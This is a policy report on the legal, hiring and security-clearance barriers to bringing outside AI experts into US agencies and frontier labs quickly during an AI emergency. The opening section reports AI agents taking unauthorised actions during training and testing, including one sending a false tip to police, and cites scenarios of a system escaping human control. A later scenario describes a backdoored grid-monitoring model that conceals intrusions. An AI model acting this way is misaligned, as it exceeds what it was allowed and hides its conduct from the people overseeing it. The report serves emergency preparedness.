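# Legal and access barriers to bringing outside experts into AI labs and government quickly

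## Who the outside experts are and what must be cleared before they can work

In emergency planning, a surge is a rapid, temporary increase in the number of people working on a crisis. An AI surge would bring many outside experts into short-term service, in government or inside a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models), after an AI system has failed dangerously or someone has stolen or misused one. The experts exist, but few could start work immediately. Before an outsider can examine a malfunctioning model for a US agency, the agency must appoint that person or sign a contract, ethics officials must review the person's shareholdings, an employer must agree to the absence, and the company that owns the model must grant access to it. Investigators may also have to approve access to classified information. Each step takes time and can end in a refusal. US rules matter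 most because most frontier labs are American. Britain is the natural comparison, as it runs a larger government testing institute.

Planning for such emergencies is young. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, worked through three scenarios: a system that escapes human control while automating AI research, a foreign theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They proposed a federal emergency response unit, written plans and regular drills. Milder versions of the first scenario have since happened. Between July and October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of those cases reached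 an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

### Where the expertise sits

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) examines how the United States would find and hire outside specialists quickly. Its six authors came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. Its best-known proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts who already hold clearances. The team interviewed current and former officials, consulted specialists outside government and searched public information. They also asked practitioners to suggest crisis scenarios, and kept those that could plausibly occur within two to five years, were clearly the federal government's responsibility, and would go substantially better with extra AI specialists. The resulting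 seven scenarios cover defence, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical threats.

Interviews suit a subject with so little public data, but they leave several of the report's timings resting on the estimates of people who have worked in the system. The map of talent outside government is, in the report's own phrase, a "best-guess approximation". Even inside government, interviewees knew of no complete list of AI specialists with clearances. The broad picture is probably safe all the same, since the imbalance it describes is so large. Frontier labs alone employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. The main pools, as the Institute for Law & AI and its partners describe them, are these:

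| Where the experts work | What they offer | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs and other companies | Nearly the full range of skills, and daily experience of the systems most likely to fail | High pay, company shares, many foreign nationals |
| Federally funded research centres, e.g. MITRE and RAND | Existing government contracts and a high share of staff with clearances | Too few people to fill the gap alone |
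| Universities | Deep theoretical knowledge; students and postdocs seldom hold company shares | Scattered, unused to operational urgency, many foreign nationals |
| Nonprofits, e.g. METR and Redwood Research | Specialised work on testing and controlling models; lower pay expectations | Small numbers |
| Independent researchers | Rare niche skills and flexible schedules | Hiring filters that look for advanced degrees |

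The map covers only US citizens, because non-citizens cannot hold a security clearance. This is a large omission, since most AI researchers in the United States with doctorates were born abroad, though that includes those who have since become citizens. The restriction is realistic for classified work but too narrow for a lab dealing with an incident on its own systems, because a lab can use many people whom an intelligence agency could not.

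O'Brien and colleagues argue that cost and the speed of the field make it impractical for government to simply employ more of these people. Leading researchers at frontier labs can earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal salaries are capped at six, so keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive pay would be prohibitively expensive. The people building the newest models also tend to know them best. Some skills are scarce everywhere. Interviewees stressed that few people combine world-class knowledge of AI with equal knowledge of biology or cybersecurity, and a crisis is too short to train more. These are good reasons not to rely on permanent staff alone, but weaker reasons for keeping that staff as small as it is now.

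### The government's own testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests new models for dangerous capabilities. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI and its partners. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published in November. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer includes a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, which raises CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15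 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

CAISI's regular funding has been flat for three fiscal years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill before Congress would raise it to $20 million, and that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. At the congressional hearing covered in the article, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, described recruiting skilled people for "tours of duty" and acknowledged that private employers easily outbid the government for them.

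CAISI's leadership has been unsettled too. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the post within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent head in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described an October plan that would have put three senior CAISI officials under Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By late November Cairncross was leaving and an acting replacement had the job, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*.

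In a surge, an outside expert needs a sponsoring office that can sign off, request the appointment, start the clearance and call the right person at the lab. CAISI has the technical knowledge and the contacts, but no lab or other agency has a legal duty to act on what it finds, as Transformer points out. Its reporting line has also changed more than once in a year, so it is hard to say in advance who would have the authority to sign off.

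Another candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Donald Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its charter includes recommending ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", i.e. without waiting for Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force is therefore well placed to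 recommend changes to emergency hiring, but it coordinates and advises, and would not supply the researchers itself.

### Two examples of the work

In one scenario from the Institute for Law & AI report, the operators of several regional power grids have jointly installed a frontier model to watch for cyberattacks. A week after a foreign adversary invades a US ally, power flows begin to fluctuate without explanation, but the model reports no problems. It has also stopped flagging a kind of intrusion attempt that it used to catch. The operators find no malware and suspect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on with a secret trigger. Leaving the model running may help the attacker, but switching it off would force the operators back onto older, fragmented systems during a crisis. The outside experts would study the model's logs and past decisions, trace how it was built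 and supplied, probe its internals for the trigger, and write detection tools that other infrastructure operators can use to check their own systems. They would also design a way for humans to override the model and help plan how to replace it without interrupting power.

In the other example, a company releases a model that can combine unclassified facts, such as observed satellite passes and orbital calculations, to reach classified conclusions about gaps in US satellite coverage. A user notices and posts about it. The Defense Department obtains legal orders to shut down access and treats the model's outputs as classified. Outside experts then work with the company, reading the model's logs and examining its weights to establish how much it has revealed and to whom. They also check whether rival models can do the same. These experts need the government's permission to see the classified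 information and the company's permission to access the model.

### Two destinations and their permissions

Government and lab are separate destinations, and an expert who is ready for one may be far from ready for the other.

| Permission | To work in government | To work inside a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal appointment, loan from an employer, or contract | Employment or consultancy contract |
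| Secrets | Security clearance for classified work | Confidentiality agreement; clearance only if the incident involves classified material |
| Conflicts of interest | Review of shares, outside pay and employer ties under federal ethics rules | The lab's own check, chiefly for ties to rivals |
| Nationality | US citizenship where the work requires a clearance | Right to work, and sometimes an export licence for a foreign national |
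| Present employer | Leave, and an agreement on who pays | Leave, and release from any contract term that bars work for a competitor |
| Practical access | Badge, computer, accounts and training | Badge, accounts and the lab's security screening |
| The model | Consent of the lab that holds it | Internal approval, anywhere from sending queries to handling the weights |

The last row applies even to a federal employee with the highest clearance, who cannot open a private company's unreleased model unless the company agrees or the law compels it. Labs use outside evaluators, but they can limit the evaluators' access or do without them altogether, according to the Associated Press. Outside access may widen a little. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that in December 2026 the companies told the White House they would hire outside auditors of model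 safety by the end of the year. An auditor who already has a contract and a login would be able to start sooner than someone new.

Employers are harder to predict. In a crisis, the experts whom the government wants to borrow also become more valuable to their employers, who may prefer to keep them. But a company whose model caused the crisis benefits from being seen to help fix it.

### Why the longest chain sets the delay

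Some of these permissions depend on others. An agency normally decides to take someone on before it sponsors a clearance, and a lab will want a signed confidentiality agreement before it shows anyone an unreleased model. Other steps can happen at the same time. For example, an expert can negotiate leave from a university while investigators check references. The total delay is therefore shorter than the sum of all the waiting times. It equals the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call the critical path.

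Suppose, with invented figures, that an appointment takes 10 days, the clearance that follows takes 40, and the employer's release takes 20 but can start on the first day. The expert can start after 50 days rather than 70, because the release runs at the same time as the other two steps. Even an immediate release would not let the expert start sooner. If the agency cut the clearance to 5 days, the appointment and clearance would take 15 days together, and the expert would have to wait for the 20-day release. Cutting 35 days from the clearance would therefore bring the start date forward by only 30.

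The slowest series of approvals differs from person to person. A researcher at a federally funded centre may already hold a clearance and wait only for a contract, while a frontier-lab employee may wait for the ethics review. If an expert cannot get a required permission, speeding up the others will not help, and the agency has to change the task or find someone else.

### Three deadlines

How quickly an expert is needed depends on the emergency, but deadlines of three days, six weeks and six months cover most of the range. Each deadline runs from when an agency or lab asks for a particular expert to when that expert can do the work, with access to the files and the model. The request may come well after the harm begins. TechRadar reports that, according to Anthropic, a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

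In the power-grid case, the decision whether to leave the model running is due within three days. Almost no process that involves an investigation or a negotiation between lawyers will start and finish in that time, so the people who can help are those who already have their permissions.

Six weeks is a suitable time limit for getting experts to work on the satellite leak, where nobody needs an answer overnight but each day of delay leaves the secret exposed. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners say that issuing a badge, a computer and accounts normally takes a few weeks, which uses up much of that time before anyone has considered a clearance.

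An expert who can start within six months could still help with the later work of a crisis, such as replacing the grid operators' compromised model and checking similar systems elsewhere. The quicker federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, so an ordinary appointment might just come through in time. A new Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence would usually come too late, because it takes at least six months and often closer to a year.

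## Legal routes for appointing or contracting an outside expert in government

The Antideficiency Act, which stops US agencies from spending money that Congress has not granted, also forbids them to accept unpaid work, including from outside researchers, unless another rule allows it. Without this ban, an agency could take on work it had no money for and leave Congress to pay for it.

Few exceptions to the ban apply across the whole government. The Institute for Law & AI lists student volunteers, assistants to disabled employees, emergencies involving the protection of life or property, and formally appointed experts who give up their pay. The emergency exception might cover someone who helps to keep a power grid running. It fits the satellite leak less well, and it would not give the volunteer a clearance or access to a lab's model in either case. A formal appointment without pay is safer.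 The Office of Personnel Management's *Expert and Consultant Pay* allows one if the expert waives any claim to pay in writing beforehand. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), such unpaid service "is not volunteer service", so the ban does not apply.

Whether or not money changes hands, then, the agency needs a legal vehicle: a loan of staff, an appointment or a contract.

### Borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits

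The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets an agency borrow someone who remains on the staff of a university, a federally funded research centre or a qualifying nonprofit. For-profit companies cannot lend staff under the Act, which rules out most frontier-lab researchers. OpenAI has both a nonprofit and a company. The Institute for Law & AI thinks OpenAI's eligibility is unclear and would depend partly on which of the two employed the researcher. Independent researchers are ineligible because they have no employer to lend them.

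eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the procedure as it stood in June 2026. The researcher must have worked for the lending organization for at least 90 days in a career position. If the lender is a nonprofit, the agency must check its articles of incorporation, bylaws and tax status, then certify it. The agency, the lender and the researcher must then sign a written agreement before the assignment begins. The assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more. The researcher can lead a project but cannot supervise federal employees.

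A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The Institute for Law & AI expects METR and Redwood Research to qualify, but a small safety group that works mainly for companies might have trouble. An organisation cannot be certified in advance, because the agency considers certification only when there is a particular person to borrow. Certification is permanent and may apply throughout the government, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *IPA Toolkit*. One routine assignment could therefore remove this step in a later emergency.

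IPA hiring typically takes three to six months, and sometimes a year, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that advises on federal hiring. No rule sets a minimum. The Institute for Law & AI thinks lawyers could in theory settle a first agreement within days, but that a rush of new lending institutions could stretch the agency's review to two weeks or more. An agreement signed in advance can let the researcher work only when the agency needs them, with no fixed days or hours.

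A signed agreement does not guarantee that the researcher will come. Under the regulation, either the agency or the lender can end an assignment at any time and is expected to give 30 days' notice only "where possible". A university might agree in January to lend its best specialist in model backdoors and refuse in June, when its own systems are at risk. The assignment also ends automatically if the researcher leaves the lender's employment.

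### The dispute over outside funding

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), an agency and the organization lending it an expert can split the cost of the assignment however they agree. A charitable foundation can also give the lending organization money to cover the cost, though most agencies could not accept such a gift directly. This flexibility makes the IPA attractive to agencies with small budgets, but critics have accused donors of using it to buy influence.

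The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to trace one IPA appointment. Jason Matheny, a White House official who had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to several agencies that AI fellows brought in under the IPA might be shaping policy to suit their organisations' funders.

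Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them, and its documents show financial ties but no instructions from a donor.

They also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House. The objection still remained, because it concerned who funded CSET. A rule requiring agencies to always pay would therefore not settle the dispute.

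The case for outside funding is mostly practical. The Institute for Law & AI argues that it can bring in people the government could not otherwise afford, on their normal salaries and at little or no public cost. Organizations that lend staff may also find it easier to keep paying someone who is away for three weeks than for two years. Someone on a short technical assignment has less scope to shape policy than someone in a White House job, but a funder with shares in a rival developer could still gain a great deal from advice to shut down a model. Outside funding is therefore easier to justify for diagnosis and repair than for advice on what the government should restrict.

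### Appointing experts and consultants

Company employees can enter through a different law, 5 U.S.C. 3109, which allows temporary or intermittent appointments of experts and consultants. An agency can use it only with authorisation from Congress, which almost all agencies have. The Food and Drug Administration appears to be the most prominent exception. An authorised agency writes a job description, checks that the job falls within the legal limits, and makes the appointment. It does not have to hold a competition or sign an agreement with the expert's employer.

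Basic pay cannot exceed the top of the ordinary federal scale, about $163,000 a year in 2025 before any local supplement. Experts who waive their pay may keep their salary from their usual employer, which federal law forbids for most government employees. A lab could therefore lend an engineer at no cost to the agency, subject to the conflict-of-interest rules. Experts who work only intermittently can hold the appointment indefinitely.

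The main difficulty is the limit on what work these appointees can do. The General Services Administration's guide *Appointment of Consultants to FACA* bars them from managing staff, making final decisions on substantive policy, filling in during staff shortages, or doing work that regular employees perform. The last restriction is awkward for CAISI, whose regular employees test AI models. An outsider brought in to help them test a dangerous model would be doing much the same work, so the agency's reviewers might narrow or reject the role. An energy agency with no model-testing staff could make the same appointment more easily.

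Reviewers have reason to be careful, because government auditors found in 1991 that almost one-third of the appointments they examined at nine federal offices were improper, as OPM noted when it drafted the current rules. In 1992 Congress told OPM to regulate the practice. Agencies must now maintain a system of controls over these appointments, and some have little practice in using it. The Federal Trade Commission had only two unpaid experts and consultants in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years and nine in 2021, and its inspector general found no documented process for recruiting them. An appointment could in principle be quick, but an agency used to having at most nine such people may struggle to appoint 30 in a week.

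### Schedule A and the 60-day appointment

Schedule A lists exceptions to competitive federal hiring for jobs where the usual examination of candidates is impracticable. The most useful exception in a crisis covers any position with a "critical hiring need". The July 2026 text in eCFR's *Excepted Service* allows an agency to appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment by up to 30 more if the work is essential. OPM's *What hiring flexibilities are available for agencies to quickly staff critical positions* confirms that the agency does not need OPM's approval.

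Under this exception, the expert can come from a company and do the same work as regular staff, which avoids two of the problems above. The regulation also expressly allows an agency to fill a job this way while it waits for clearances, so an expert could start on unclassified logs in the meantime. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an agency could complete the appointment in days or a couple of weeks, although Schedule A hiring generally takes weeks or months. The agency must pay the expert itself because this exception has no provision for waiving pay.

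The drawback is the limit of 60 days in any 12-month period. If the badge, computer and accounts take three weeks after the appointment begins, a third of the time will be gone before the expert can do much. The same person could not return for a second crisis that autumn.

Other Schedule A exceptions allow longer appointments. University faculty can serve up to 130 working days a year in scientific or analytical posts, without the lending agreement that the IPA requires. Another exception covers technical experts whom an agency consults temporarily or intermittently, and does not bar them from doing regular employees' work. A third allows appointments of up to four years through exchange programmes with industry, but an agency would have to design the programme first.

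OPM can also create new exceptions without asking Congress. The Revolving Door Project's *Surge Hiring Memo 2* (2021) recommended this method for filling critical gaps, shortly after OPM had used it to let agencies hire people for an emergency response. OPM did so again after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, authorising temporary Schedule A appointments for people carrying out the order, according to Government Executive (2024). That took about two months, which is fast for a new hiring rule but too slow for an emergency on the power grid.

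An agency that needs someone to run the whole response could use a limited emergency appointment to the Senior Executive Service, the government's top tier of managers, since the routes above are not designed for that. The appointment lasts up to 18 months and requires a "bona fide, unanticipated, urgent need", according to OPM.

### Hiring through a contract

An agency can also buy the expert's services. Selecting a supplier through the usual process can take up to two years. But under the purchasing rules that the Institute for Law & AI reviewed in November 2025, a contracting officer could bypass full competition in cases of "unusual and compelling urgency". The agency then does not have to advertise the work publicly, and the supplier does not have to complete the normal registration first. A rival's formal protest would not automatically halt the contract, as it otherwise might. The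 President does not have to declare an emergency for the exception to apply. Other purchasing requirements still apply, and the Institute does not estimate how long an urgent contract for AI experts would take.

Some agencies could redirect contracts they already have. Many intelligence contracts allow the agency to change the work if its mission requires it, according to an expert the Institute consulted. The General Services Administration also runs Alliant 2, a government-wide contract that covers AI. Its suppliers mostly modernise computer systems, though, and few may know how to search a frontier model for a backdoor.

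A better option is a standing contract written for the purpose. The agency chooses several suppliers and agrees the general terms in advance, then orders specific work as needed. Setting up the contract generally takes several months or more. Each order then takes weeks, or one to two months at most, according to people the Institute interviewed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has long used such contracts to prepare for disasters. The weak point for AI is competition, because a handful of companies employ much of the talent and one of them may have built the model that failed.

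A few agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, can use other transaction agreements, which fall outside the main purchasing rules. The government used them extensively for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. They are for research and prototypes, so an agency could use one to develop a new tool for detecting backdoors but probably not just to hire people. Because every term is negotiable, they can also take longer to set up than an ordinary contract. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, lacks the general authority to use them.

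Under any contract, the supplier's staff may not perform "inherently governmental" functions, meaning work that requires exercising discretion on the government's behalf. They may gather facts, write software and give advice. In the satellite example, a contractor could establish which of the model's answers revealed gaps in coverage, but a federal official would have to decide whether to classify them. Contractors also cannot direct federal employees. An agency that wants to supervise outsiders day to day like its own staff needs a personal services contract, which Congress must specifically authorise.

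The agency also needs enough in-house expertise to question what contractors tell it. White House guidance requires this so that officials do not approve recommendations they cannot assess. The number of permanent staff therefore limits how many contractors an office as small as CAISI could properly oversee at once, even when outsiders do most of the work.

The table compares the routes, and its times exclude security clearances. No agency has yet tried a large AI surge, so the times for the IPA and Schedule A are estimates based on ordinary practice or on the Institute for Law & AI's reading of the rules.

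| Route | Who is eligible | Who pays | Main limits | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, federally funded research centres and qualifying nonprofits | Agency, lender or both | No supervision of federal staff; lender can withdraw | Typically 3–6 months, up to a year |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the expertise, including company staff | Agency, unless the expert waives pay | No regular employees' work; no final policy decisions | Potentially short, but depends on internal review |
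| Schedule A, critical need | Almost anyone, including company staff | Agency | 60 days in any 12 months | Possibly days to two weeks |
| Schedule A, faculty | College and university faculty | Agency | 130 working days a year | Weeks to months |
| Urgent contract | Companies and other suppliers | Agency | No inherently governmental work | Shorter than a competitive contract |
| Order under a standing contract | Suppliers already on the contract | Agency | No inherently governmental work | Weeks, up to two months |
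| Other transaction agreement | Companies, nonprofits and universities | Agency, sometimes with the supplier | Research and prototypes; few agencies | Sometimes longer than an ordinary contract |

### What changed in 2026

The largest recent test of fast technical hiring is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. It aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of one to two years. The Institute for Law & AI's article *US Tech Force* explains that OPM finds and assesses candidates, while individual agencies appoint them under Schedule A and pay them. Partner companies can nominate experienced managers, who either resign or take unpaid leave from their company. The first partners OPM named included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but not Anthropic.

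Schedule A exempted Tech Force from the usual competitive hiring process, which takes about 100 days, but recruits were still slow to start. Applications closed in early February 2026. By May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. By mid-November the programme had about 500 engineers, half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers, roughly half of* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* attributes part of the problem to agencies sharing a list of candidates but still making selections and offers separately. A hiring surge that relied on the same offices would probably face the same delays, even under a permissive hiring rule.

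The Tech Force programme made it easier to borrow company employees. In March the Justice Department (2026) advised that members could generally keep company shares that vest during their service. It assumed that they would stay out of matters affecting their company, so the advice would not allow an OpenAI engineer to investigate an OpenAI model. The first recruit directly from a partner company had started by June, according to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*.

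Other changes matter less in emergencies. In August OPM told agencies to put technology recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). A new employment category, Schedule Policy/Career, weakens job protections for career officials in policy roles (COSSA, *OPM Final Rule Expands Excepted Service, Raises Workforce Concerns*), but does not help agencies bring in short-term experts. The 60-day limit on critical-need appointments was still in the regulations in July.

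The Institute for Law & AI recommends a Schedule A exception for AI crises, which could let experts serve longer than 60 days. OPM could create it without Congress. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, promised more exchanges with private employers in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026). To avoid the Tech Force's delays, agencies would have to choose the experts and finish their paperwork before needing them.

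## Security clearances

An appointment or contract lets an outside expert work for an agency, but Executive Order 13526 sets three further conditions for seeing classified files. An agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must need the particular information for the job. The finding of eligibility, commonly called a "security clearance," takes by far the longest.

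Officials decide need to know separately for each piece of information. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance who is studying a power-grid model has no right to read classified material about satellites. Even intelligence about an attack on the grid reaches the researcher only if the official who holds it realises that it would help.

### Secret, Top Secret and compartmented access

Information is classified as Secret if a leak could cause serious damage to national security, and as Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Investigators rely mainly on records to clear someone for Secret. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant, and often employers, neighbours and friends.

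Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is a further category, mostly about intelligence sources and methods, that agencies keep within formal access control systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2008) set separate standards for access to SCI, and a Top Secret clearance does not include that access. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test. Nuclear weapons data has its own clearances, L and Q, which roughly match Secret and Top Secret.

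### From sponsorship to a secure room

Suppose a defence contractor wants a university researcher to help with the satellite leak. The researcher cannot apply for a clearance alone. Under the contractor rules in eCFR, the company can request one before the researcher joins only if the researcher has accepted a written job offer in writing. The job must then begin within 45 days of the clearance. The company also needs its own clearance, which eCFR allows only for a legitimate government need, and separate approval to store classified material. A small AI safety group with no classified contracts would have neither. If the agency took on the researcher directly, it would sponsor the clearance and follow its own procedures.

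The researcher next fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, on past jobs, finances, relatives, foreign contacts, drug use and any criminal record. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, officials from five of seven agencies said this usually takes 3 to 10 days. Correcting mistakes takes another 2 to 5 days. Investigators also return some cases because fingerprints are missing or the wrong type of investigation was requested. They returned about 3.4% of cases for these reasons in early 2026, and each took an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of clearance reform.

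The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95% of federal background investigations. An adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 guidelines and decides whether to grant the clearance. Researchers who receive one sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness and are trained in handling classified material.

The published average clearance times cover only the period up to the adjudicator's decision, but the researcher still needs a place to work. Compartmented material stays in specially built rooms where phones are forbidden, on computers cut off from the internet. A consultant to a contractor may not see classified material away from the contractor's premises, except on an authorised visit. For AI work, a suitable computer may be harder to find than a room, because studying a frontier model's internals takes specialised hardware and software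 that a secure site may not have. The sponsor would have to find an approved system that can run the model, or get one approved, while the clearance is being processed.

### How long it takes

In the spring quarter of 2026, a first Top Secret clearance for contractor staff took an average of 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. Getting the case to investigators took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance took an average of 197 days, with 21, 59 and 117 days for the same stages. Both averages are too long for a six-month deadline, and seeking a Secret clearance instead of a Top Secret one would save only 46 days.

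The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives much shorter official times for the same quarter, at 60 days for Top Secret cases and 40 for Secret. But these figures cover only the investigation and exclude the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs explains that they also cover the whole government, including a very large number of military recruits, so the averages are quite different from those for contractors.

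| Period | People covered | Cases counted | Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | Contractors | Fastest 90% | End to end | 227 days | 156 days |
| April–June 2026 | Contractors | All | End to end | 243 days | 197 days |
| January–March 2026 | Whole government | Fastest 90% | Investigation | 57 days | 44 days |
| April–June 2026 | Whole government | Fastest 90% | Investigation | 60 days | 40 days |
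| Current target | Whole government | All, once the new reporting is in place | End to end | 75 days | 40 days |

The figure rose from the 227 days that ClearanceJobs reported to 243, but this does not prove that the process slowed down, because DCSA switched from counting the fastest 90% of cases to counting all of them. The contractor figures are the better guide for a surge because an AI company's engineer has more in common with a contractor's new hire than with an 18-year-old recruit. Contractor cases still vary widely around the average, and a simple one might take 90 days and a complicated one 300.

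The average time for contractors is more than three times the target for Top Secret and nearly five times the target for Secret. For investigations alone, the council's progress report sets goals of 45 days for Top Secret and 15 for Secret, while its supplement gives 60 and 20. The latest figure for Top Secret investigations is 60 days, which meets the supplement's goal but not the progress report's. Secret investigations miss both goals.

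For contractors, faster adjudication would help most, because it now takes longer than the investigation at both clearance levels. Even with an instant investigation, a Top Secret applicant would still wait 146 days. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours. The averages for that quarter do not yet show gains on that scale. Software that decides cases automatically may matter more. By early 2026, 37 agencies were using it, though only for cases with little or no sign of risk.

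Rising demand can quickly undo these gains. DCSA's backlog fell to 98,000 cases in January 2026, then climbed above 152,000 by the spring quarter as agencies hired more people and monitoring of existing clearance holders produced more alerts to resolve. Three hundred AI experts would add 0.2% to that backlog, so moving them to the front would delay other applicants very little.

### Errors in the official times

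GAO checked 42 official statistics on clearance times for one quarter of 2024 and found 36 (86%) inaccurate. DCSA's method left out slow cases, which caused 30 of the errors. Planners who relied on older figures would therefore have underestimated how long clearances take.

The rules required DCSA to drop the 10% of cases with the longest total times, then calculate every average from the remaining cases. Instead, DCSA dropped the slowest 10% separately for each stage, which can hide delays. In an invented example, eight of ten applicants each spend 50 days in investigation and 50 in adjudication. The ninth spends 300 days in investigation and 50 in adjudication, and the tenth spends 50 in investigation and 250 in adjudication. The correct method drops only the ninth applicant, so the average adjudication takes about 72 days. DCSA's method drops the tenth applicant's adjudication from that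 average, which lowers it to 50 days.

A mistake in calculating processing times affected 95% of the clearances completed across government and made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. For example, officials recorded that the General Services Administration took an average of 28 days to start a case, when the correct average was 36. Official times also counted only from when the applicant submitted the form, which left out up to 15 days of filling it in and correcting it.

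DCSA corrected its method for data from October 2024 onwards, so the 2026 figures should be free of that error. But GAO reported that average times for a first Top Secret clearance rose steadily from fiscal year 2022 to 2025, and in July 2026 it still listed the reliability of clearance data as an unsolved problem.

### Drug use and foreign contacts

The 13 guidelines are the same for every agency, but agencies apply them differently. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies show almost no tolerance for past drug use, while others may overlook it if it happened several years ago. Most US states now allow some marijuana use and a few have legalised certain psychedelics, but state law does not determine federal clearance decisions. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the standards may disqualify or deter people from places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.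 Applicants who lie about drug use on the form can be refused for dishonesty.

Some agencies will grant a waiver for a person they badly need, but they decide case by case, and the extra step takes time. The Institute suggests shorter look-back periods or wider use of waivers. Shorter periods seem better suited to an emergency, because applicants could know before applying whether they were eligible, and the agency would not have to argue over each person.

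Foreign ties are likely to affect even more AI researchers. One guideline covers foreign influence, including the risk that another government could pressure someone through relatives abroad. A naturalised citizen with parents in China and co-authors in several countries may well get a clearance eventually, but investigators have more to check. Cases that involve foreign ties, money problems, crime or drugs can take far longer than average. The concern is also serious in this field, because a foreign state that has stolen a model's weights has good reason to want a source among the people investigating the theft.

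### Interim clearances and priority processing

An interim clearance, which the rules now call temporary eligibility, lets someone see classified information while the investigation continues. DCSA's *Interim Clearances* says the agency routinely considers every contractor applicant for one. Adjudicators review the questionnaire and existing government records, and decide at about the time the investigation opens. Experts consulted by the Institute for Law & AI said this can save several months.

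The contractor rules allow an interim clearance only if no adverse information calls the person's eligibility into question. This condition excludes many of the people a surge would want. A researcher who used psychedelics two years ago might get a full clearance after explaining the circumstances, but be refused an interim one because nobody has yet looked into them. An interim clearance normally lasts a year at most, and the holder cannot appeal if the government withdraws it.

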